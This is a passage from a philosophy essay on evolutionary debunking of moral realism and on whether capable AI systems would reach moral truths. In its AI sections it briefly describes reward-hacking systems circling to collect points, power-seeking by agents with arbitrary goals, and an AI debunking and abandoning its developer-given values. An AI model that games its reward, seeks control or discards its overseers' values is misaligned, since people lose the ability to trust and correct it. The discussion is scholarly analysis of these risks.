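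The debunker could let us keep using our standards while we assess her evidence. But then we may also keep judging that, because past tigers ate meat, we have reason to expect the next one to. We can conclude that selection gave us a correct standard. Street rejects this kind of reply as question-begging when realists appeal to the badness of pain.

Street can say that she is only showing that realism leads to scepticism about our standards, which she treats as a reason to give up realism. Vavova replies that Street must still show that the scepticism follows. To do that, Street has to give the realist a good reason, by the realist's own standards, to think those standards mistaken, and Vavova has argued that nobody could do this.

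Vavova's reply may be too quick, because a debunker can use the realist's standards to test those same standards. If the standards implied that they were untrustworthy, the realist would have a problem. But our ordinary standards don't seem to imply this. By those standards, a habit of inference that has long led to true beliefs about tigers deserves some trust.

Vavova compares debunking arguments that challenge too much to disagreements that are too deep. Suppose you disagree with Anne about abortion but agree with her about most other moral questions. Her opinion may give you good reason to reconsider yours. Clarisse is a psychopath who disagrees with you about every moral question. Her opinion about abortion should trouble you much less, because you share no moral views by which to judge that she is likely to be right. It would be even harder to learn from someone who disagreed with you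 about what counts as evidence.

A debunker can avoid all this by aiming only at morality, but Vavova points out that the debunker then needs a principled reason for stopping there. Joyce thinks there is one. According to Cowie and Rowland, he holds that evolutionary debunking arguments don't apply to our standards of evidence. He also finds it plausible that reasons for belief are instrumental, that is, that they depend on what believing the truth does for us, and implausible that moral reasons are. The tiger example gives him some support, because nobody can explain why our habit of inference was useful without mentioning the true beliefs it produced. The example doesn't help a debunker who also wants to be a realist about epistemic reasons, since those reasons are missing from the explanation just as moral duties are.

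### Reasons for belief as companions in guilt

Cuneo and Rowland use epistemic reasons to defend morality against error theory, which has sources other than evolution. Many error theorists argue that morality requires categorical reasons, which apply to people whatever they want, and that no such reasons exist. If you like blueberry muffins, you have a reason to buy some, but the reason disappears if you don't. By contrast, anyone who sees a child drowning seems to have a reason to help, whatever her desires. Rowland's argument has five steps:

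1. According to error theory, there are no categorical reasons.
2. If there are no categorical reasons, there are no epistemic reasons.
3. There are epistemic reasons.
4. So there are categorical reasons. (From 2 and 3.)
5. So error theory is false. (From 1 and 4.)

Rowland supports step 2 by pointing out that dinosaur bones are a reason for everyone to believe that dinosaurs once existed, even people who would rather not. The argument for step 3 is that knowledge requires justified belief, and justified belief requires a reason. So if there were no epistemic reasons, nobody would know anything. But anyone who believes that there is thought knows that there is.

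In *The Normative Web* (2007), Cuneo argued that the view that there are no epistemic reasons has unwelcome consequences. If it were true, we would have no reason to believe it or anything else, no belief would be better justified than another, and there could be no arguments for anything.

These consequences would be especially bad for Joyce, an error theorist who also argues that our moral beliefs are unjustified. To call a belief unjustified is to judge it by epistemic standards. If there are no epistemic reasons, our moral beliefs are unjustified only in the way that all beliefs are, and the evolutionary evidence gives no one a reason to change their mind.

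Some error theorists, including Jonas Olson and Bart Streumer, have been willing to give up epistemic reasons as well. They are right that a theory may be true even if nobody has a reason to believe it, but this is an awkward point to make while trying to persuade others of the theory.

### Does the analogy hold?

Cowie (2014), in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, grants that epistemic reasons exist and share every feature that makes moral reasons suspect, but he thinks the comparison still fails to defend morality. If we know that epistemic reasons exist because denying them is self-defeating, this doesn't support moral reasons, because denying those is not self-defeating. Someone can consistently hold that there are excellent reasons to believe that nothing is wrong. If we instead know that epistemic reasons exist because some beliefs are obviously better justified than others,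 then we could say directly that torturing babies for fun is obviously wrong, without the comparison with belief.

Cowie compares the first case with the argument that we should accept numbers because science needs them. Philosophers who accept numbers for this reason don't conclude that objects outside space and time are unproblematic, and they still reject any such objects that science doesn't need. Similarly, we might have to accept categorical reasons for belief and still reject categorical reasons for action.

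Rowland, who now publishes as Rach Cosker-Rowland, answered that numbers are the wrong comparison. *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments* (Cosker-Rowland 2015) argues that moral and epistemic reasons are the same relation connecting different things. "Bank" has unrelated meanings in "river bank" and "savings bank", but "reason" doesn't seem to change meaning this way. We can say that a girl's drowning is a reason both to believe that she needs help and to help her, using the word only once. If the relation is the same, accepting moral reasons means accepting more things of a kind we already accept, which is a much smaller commitment than accepting a new kind.

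Cosker-Rowland imagines a parent who returns from a remote island and finds that his small daughter can answer every question about it, although he somehow knows that there is no explanation for this. He should still doubt that other people are clairvoyant, but he should no longer be surprised when she answers another question about the island. Similarly, Cosker-Rowland thinks that once we know that some categorical reasons exist, the strangeness of such reasons is no longer enough to make us doubt others.

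This reply answers the charge that categorical reasons are strange better than it answers the evolutionary argument. The father can trust his daughter's next answer because he has checked the earlier ones. We can check many of our beliefs about tigers, but those checks don't show whether our beliefs about duties are as reliable.

In *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015), Cowie distinguishes reasons for belief from evidential support, which is the relation between a piece of evidence and whatever it makes more probable. A departure board shows a train leaving at 08:25. An error theorist can agree that this makes an 08:25 departure likely and deny that it gives anyone a categorical reason to believe in one. This gives the defender of morality two options:

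- If epistemic reasons are something more than evidential support, the error theorist can deny that they exist, just as she denies that torture is wrong. Cowie thinks they are something more. We may have evidence about a matter of no interest or use to us, such as the number of tiles on a stranger's roof. The evidence counts in favour of the truth of some answer, but it is hard to see why it should count in favour of our believing it.
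- If epistemic reasons are only evidential support, they exist, but they are not mysterious, because they consist in facts about probability. Cowie thinks no similar reduction is available for moral reasons, so they remain suspect.

Rowland had already argued that the objections to reducing moral reasons to ordinary facts apply equally to epistemic reasons. Cowie replies that belief and action differ in ways that might explain why only the epistemic reduction works. Many error theorists think that a reason for action must be able to motivate people, and that only desires motivate, but we can form a belief without wanting anything. A belief also succeeds as a belief only if it is true, whereas a desire succeeds whenever we get what we want, however bad that is.

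Cowie's distinction is close to Street's distinction between the likelihood claim and the reason claim, and it gives a debunker a way to answer Vavova. The debunker can stop claiming that we have an independent reason to give up our moral beliefs, and claim only that the evidence does not make them likely to be true. She must then be able to trust her judgements of likelihood. As Cowie notes, evidence makes something probable only against a background of other information. A creature that assumed nature was about to change would treat the fact that past tigers ate meat as evidence that the next one will eat grass. We can say that such creatures would have been eaten, so selection favoured background assumptions that fit the world, at least about ordinary things like tigers.

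### What companionship can prove

A companion in guilt has to be open to the same charge as morality. In the 1980s and 1990s, many philosophers compared moral properties with colours to show that facts can depend on our responses and we can still be wrong about them. Cowie and Rowland report the objection that colours are not normative: a rose's redness does not by itself give anyone a reason to do or believe anything. Epistemic reasons are normative, so they are better companions in this respect. But Joyce argues that error theory rests on several connected arguments, so answering the one about categorical reasons leaves others unanswered, including the one from evolution. *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, a review of Cowie and Rowland's collection, includes the reply that nearly all error theorists are moved largely by the strangeness of moral facts, so the theory would be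 much weaker without the argument from strangeness.

How much a companion can help also depends on how sure we are that the argument applies to it. If you are 99% sure that our standards of evidence are sound, and certain that the debunking argument would undermine them if it worked, you should be at most 1% confident that it works. If you are only 70% sure that it would undermine them, there is a 30% chance that it could work without undermining them, so your confidence that it works can be as high as 31%. Standards of evidence, unlike trees, are companions that hardly anyone would give up, but philosophers dispute whether the evolutionary argument applies to them.

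Even a perfect companion would show only that the debunking argument goes wrong somewhere. Suppose a witness identifies two men as burglars, but hospital records show that one of them was in surgery that night. The police should stop relying on the witness, but they still don't know where the other man was or why the witness made a mistake. They could also trust the witness enough to doubt the records. Olson and Streumer make a similar choice when they give up epistemic reasons rather than error theory.

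For beliefs about tigers, we can at least explain why creatures like us came to make inferences that lead to the truth. To do the same for morality, the realist needs a separate explanation of why our moral beliefs tend to be true, such as those that naturalists and third-factor theorists have tried to give.

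## Would optimised AI systems arrive at moral truths?

All humans share the same evolutionary ancestry, so nobody can compare human values with those of thinkers who have a different history. Examples of such thinkers, such as Darwin's moralising bees and Street's moralising lions, are imaginary. Some authors on artificial intelligence think that capable AI systems could supply the comparison. Developers produce these systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs score well, so natural selection did not shape them directly. If such a system reached our moral beliefs by reasoning, a realist could take the agreement as a sign that both the system and humans had found the truth.

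Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, uses a comparison with mathematics to explain the hope that AI systems would arrive at moral truths. A human being, an AI and an extraterrestrial who prove a theorem correctly all get the same result. If moral truths are like mathematical truths, she thinks, there is a decent chance that people and AI systems will come to agree about them. She does not say this is certain, because it would still be an open question what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them.

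### Finding, believing and being moved

Many people hope for more than agreement. They hope that a very capable AI would also behave well. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses a version of this argument by Olle Häggström, which we can set out in five steps:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes.
2. Reasoning can find them, so an AI that reasoned much better than we do would find them.
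3. The AI would then believe that it ought to act on them.
4. Anyone who believes that she ought to do something is moved to do it.
5. So the AI would be moved to do what is right.

Philosophers call step 4 internalism. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. So at most 41% favoured both views, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

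Philosophers dispute whether AI systems have beliefs or goals. The argument requires only that describing them as if they do helps to predict their behaviour.

The debunking argument challenges the claim that reasoning can find moral truths. An AI that starts from human moral beliefs may spot inconsistencies that we have missed, but Street would say that it is still reasoning from beliefs that evolution has distorted. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) mentions a proposal by David Pearce that would give the AI a starting point of its own. Pearce thinks that pleasure and pain reveal what is good and bad, so an advanced AI could discover this by examining its own pleasure and pain. The proposal assumes that the AI can suffer, and a debunker will ask how the AI knows that its suffering is bad and not merely something it dislikes.

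An AI could also find moral truths without believing them in the way that internalists require. Dung points out that an AI could be better than anyone at writing ethics papers and at answering "What ought I to do?" without caring about the answers. Some people, whom philosophers call amoralists, may already be like this. Internalists usually accept that an amoralist could be a professor of ethics, but they say she doesn't really judge that she ought to keep her promises, because she lacks the motivation that such a judgement requires. So if an AI said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Internalism therefore doesn't guarantee that a well-informed AI will behave well.

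The best-known objection concerns motivation. Bostrom (2012) defends his orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent AI might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make as many paperclips as possible. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, learning moral truths would not change what such an AI wanted.

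Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view, however. Even if moral beliefs can motivate action, an AI might have other desires strong enough to override them, or its intelligence might never lead it to form such beliefs. He also allows that there may be objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but an AI could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them.

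According to Dung, Peter Railton cites evidence about psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, removing an AI's moral sensitivity might damage its intelligence. Dung replies that an AI able to recognise moral considerations might still have no motive to act on them. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could reconsider that goal, but it would usually have no motive to give it up, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips.

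People do change their deepest goals, so the comparison with humans favours the hopeful argument here. Dung answers that our most basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, don't change through reflection, and that AI systems may acquire their goals differently from us. Bostrom also allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose final goal is to become compassionate and who would therefore want to alter its other goals. Similarly, an AI that wanted to do whatever is right would change its behaviour when it learned what is right. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with such an AI, but it implies that intelligence alone wouldn't produce one. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each is.

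### Selected for approval

What AI systems are likely to value depends on how developers train them. Developers first train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters compare pairs of answers and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Sekatskaya objects that the raters are not usually experts in ethics and may prefer an answer because it is well formatted or sounds confident. In her view, this trains a system to find whatever wins approval.

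An invented example shows how closely this resembles the adaptive link account. Suppose raters score answers to 100 moral questions and are mistaken about 20 of them. A system that gives the answers the raters expect wins approval every time. A system that always gives the true answer wins approval only 80 times, so training favours the first system. If the moral truth were different but the raters' opinions were the same, the scores would not change. An explanation of why the successful system condemns cruelty must mention that raters condemn it, but need not mention that cruelty is wrong. Hofmann's account of praise and blame had the same weakness, since it explained only how people came to track one another's moral opinions.

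The earlier stage of training doesn't help the realist either. Predicting the next word in a newspaper editorial about slavery requires knowing what people write about slavery, not whether they are right.

A realist can reply that the raters may be right about most things, in which case the system will be right about them too. But the system's moral judgements would give her no new evidence, because we would trust them only as far as we already trusted the raters'. The debunking argument undermines the system's judgements no more than ours, and for the same reason.

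Developers can also use rewards unrelated to approval, such as points in a video game. Dung argues that we can train a system to do well by almost any standard of reward, and he takes this as some evidence that the orthogonality thesis holds for systems built in this way. He mentions systems that went round in circles indefinitely because doing so collected points. He leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks under just any reward. Ward adds that a system trained on a reward may not adopt that reward as its own goal, so we can't simply infer what it will pursue from what its developers rewarded. Still, nothing in this kind of training makes a system likely to arrive at moral truths.

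### What training can check

Raters' approval can mislead a system about facts too, but developers can often score factual answers without it. Suppose the 100 questions are about whether it will rain on each of 100 days, and the same raters would be wrong about 20 of them. If developers score the answers by whether it rained, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, a system that copies the raters gets 80 and an accurate one gets 100. Training then favours accuracy, just as selection at the waterhole favoured animals that fled at the right moments.

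Mathematics has a different kind of check, in which a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language and a simple program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. A system trained on this check cannot earn its reward with an argument that only sounds convincing. But the program does not check whether the axioms are true. A computer could also check what follows from moral principles written in a formal language. People who disagree about morality mostly disagree about the principles, though, and the program could check what follows from the bees' principles just as well as from ours.

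Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, uses the board game Go to describe what it would take for an AI to have an ethics of its own. Lu argues that the moral outputs of current language models reflect their designers' principles, and compares these models to Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using its programmers' rules and a great deal of calculation. Lu's model for an AI with its own ethics is AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo and its successors found strategies that nobody had taught them, which professionals began to study and copy. Lu thinks that if an AI similarly developed new moral principles that people learned from, we would have reason to credit it with its own morality.

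Lu asks when a morality belongs to the AI, not when it is true, and the comparison with Go is less helpful for deciding whether a morality is true. Professionals had good reason to copy AlphaGo's strange moves because those moves won games, but if an AI proposed a strange moral principle, we could only check whether it fitted our other moral judgements.

Researchers who train models to argue about ethics face this problem. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that rules cannot verify a moral justification the way they can verify an answer in arithmetic. In the experiment, a language model wrote moral arguments and compared them in pairs on several aspects of quality, and its verdicts served as the reward. The verdicts resembled those of human annotators. However, the training made models "decisive but pliable", and the paper warns that such training may select for how arguments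 sound. The agreement with annotators shows that the model could recognise what people count as a good argument, which is a fact about people rather than about moral truth.

### How much agreement is worth

If three independent forecasters each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and yes and no are equally likely, then they are right about 98% of the time when all three agree (0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³)). If two of them copy the third, the figure stays at 80%. In ethics we also don't know how accurate each judge is, because nobody has been able to score a moral judge against the truth.

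Language models are far from independent of us or of one another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Delphi, whose developers trained it on 1.75 million human moral judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. If such a system agrees with Americans, that is a sign that the training worked. Models can also influence people. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested whether models with a built-in moral outlook can change people's moral inclinations and, as its title indicates, found that they can. The more people take their opinions from such models, the less we can infer from agreement between the two.

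Agreement among humans has similar limits. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, discusses whether people would come to share an accurate moral view and be motivated to act on it. People now agree about the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. They also have reasons to conform. After years of pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced in 1890 that a revelation had prohibited polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done little moral reflection so far. The essay compares them to walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

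### What studies of language models have found

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how much language models agree in their moral judgements. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found the models' reasoning "broadly convergent". They all recognised famous examples such as the trolley problem, connected them with the standard theories and warned that reasonable people disagree. But the study notes that famous dilemmas may prompt rehearsed summaries of the debate, so the models may have been agreeing about what philosophers have written rather than about what is right.

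Some of the agreement is less impressive than it looks because there are so few possible answers. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), for example, instructed models to act as impartial evaluators and call a person's behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. Two judges who answered such questions by tossing coins would agree about half the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

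*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared models' moral verdicts with those of the majority of human annotators. The strongest model with publicly available weights agreed with the majority 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82, while the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. Several models agreed with the majority more than 90% of the time on questions of common-sense morality, but two did so only 73% of the time on questions about justice. The study also compared the reasons given for each verdict, and found that models and people gave different kinds of reasons in different proportions. Agreement on a verdict is weaker evidence of a shared grasp of the truth if the judges reach it for different reasons.

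Models' stated reasons may not explain their choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified models' justifications by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. All the models were far more consistent across dilemmas than people are. Some gave high-stage justifications for lower-stage choices.

Other results count against convergence:

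- *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used a psychological theory that divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. Models from different companies weighted these concerns differently, and each company's more advanced models were further from the human baseline. The study describes its results as preliminary, because it used few questions and few responses.
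- *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models with international surveys. On sex before marriage, opinion varied a great deal between countries, with a variance of 0.219, but for one model, GPT-2 Large, the figure was only 0.008. The models tended to treat most subjects as more acceptable, and less disputed, than people do. GPT-2 Large dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards.
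- *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that a model's moral judgements shift with the language of the question, with the character the model is playing and with how the question is framed.

The study of moral foundations could encourage a realist, since a model that was correcting human mistakes would also move away from the human baseline. But we would then expect different companies' models to converge as they improved, and the study found systematic differences between companies. It suggests that these come from each company's later training, though it cannot establish this. The effect of language is harder for the realist to explain. The wrongness of an act doesn't depend on whether someone asks about it in English, so at least some of the models' judgements are responding to something else.

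### Agreement that would mean more

Forethought suggests asking whether beings with very different starting points, including people, aliens and AI systems, would reach the same moral views under the right conditions. Language models learn from our writing, so they don't provide this test. A better test would use systems that learned about the world without learning our moral opinions. If several such systems, trained separately and for different purposes, all concluded that they ought not to be cruel, we could not say they had copied the idea from us.

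AI systems might converge on a moral rule because it is useful, whether or not it is true. Sekatskaya points out that sharks and dolphins evolved streamlined bodies separately, and that any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group. AI systems that had to cooperate might adopt similar rules. She counts this as a possible route to shared values even if moral realism is false, so such convergence would be poor evidence for realism. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) describes a less attractive kind of convergence. Agents with quite different goals tend to seek resources, control territory and neutralise competitors because these help with nearly any goal, which is no reason to think that seizing territory is right.

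Agreement between AI systems would be most persuasive on moral judgements that brought them no advantage or reward. If they agreed on a surprising answer, such as one nobody had proposed to a question about future generations, it would be hard to explain the agreement by copying or usefulness. The discovery of the blind spot is a similar case in perception, because people found it only after a theory of the eye predicted it. A debunker could still suspect that the systems shared a design flaw, but she would have to identify the flaw.

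Forethought argues that if moral realism is true, most people would probably find the correct moral view weird or even alien, and might not want to act on it. An AI that had found moral truths would therefore be hard to recognise. We would suspect it of copying our views if it agreed with us, and most people would conclude that something had gone wrong if it didn't.

### When an AI examines its own values

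Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider what would happen if an AI applied a debunking argument to itself. It would know that humans had chosen its initial values, that natural selection had shaped those humans, and that people often try to influence others' values for reasons unrelated to truth. It might then give up the values its developers intended, as some children reject a strict upbringing when they come to think their parents put undue pressure on them. Hiding the argument from the AI might make things worse, because if it discovered that someone had removed information about debunking, it might infer that the information would have justified changing its values.

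Dale and Saad argue that even telling an AI to follow whichever moral theory is true requires a judgement about values, which a sufficiently ambitious debunking argument would also call into question. They recommend building systems that err towards changing their values too little, because responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding well would not make a dangerous one safe.

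Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only if a large majority or all of its members agreed. To test it, researchers could show the members fabricated evidence that our belief that early death is bad has an evolutionary origin unconnected with any objective moral fact. The members would then vote on whether to kill someone, who would not in fact exist, in return for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against would be enough to prevent it. Dale and Saad report no trial of this proposal. In their illustration, the members are three copies of one language model with different further training, so they might all make the same mistake.
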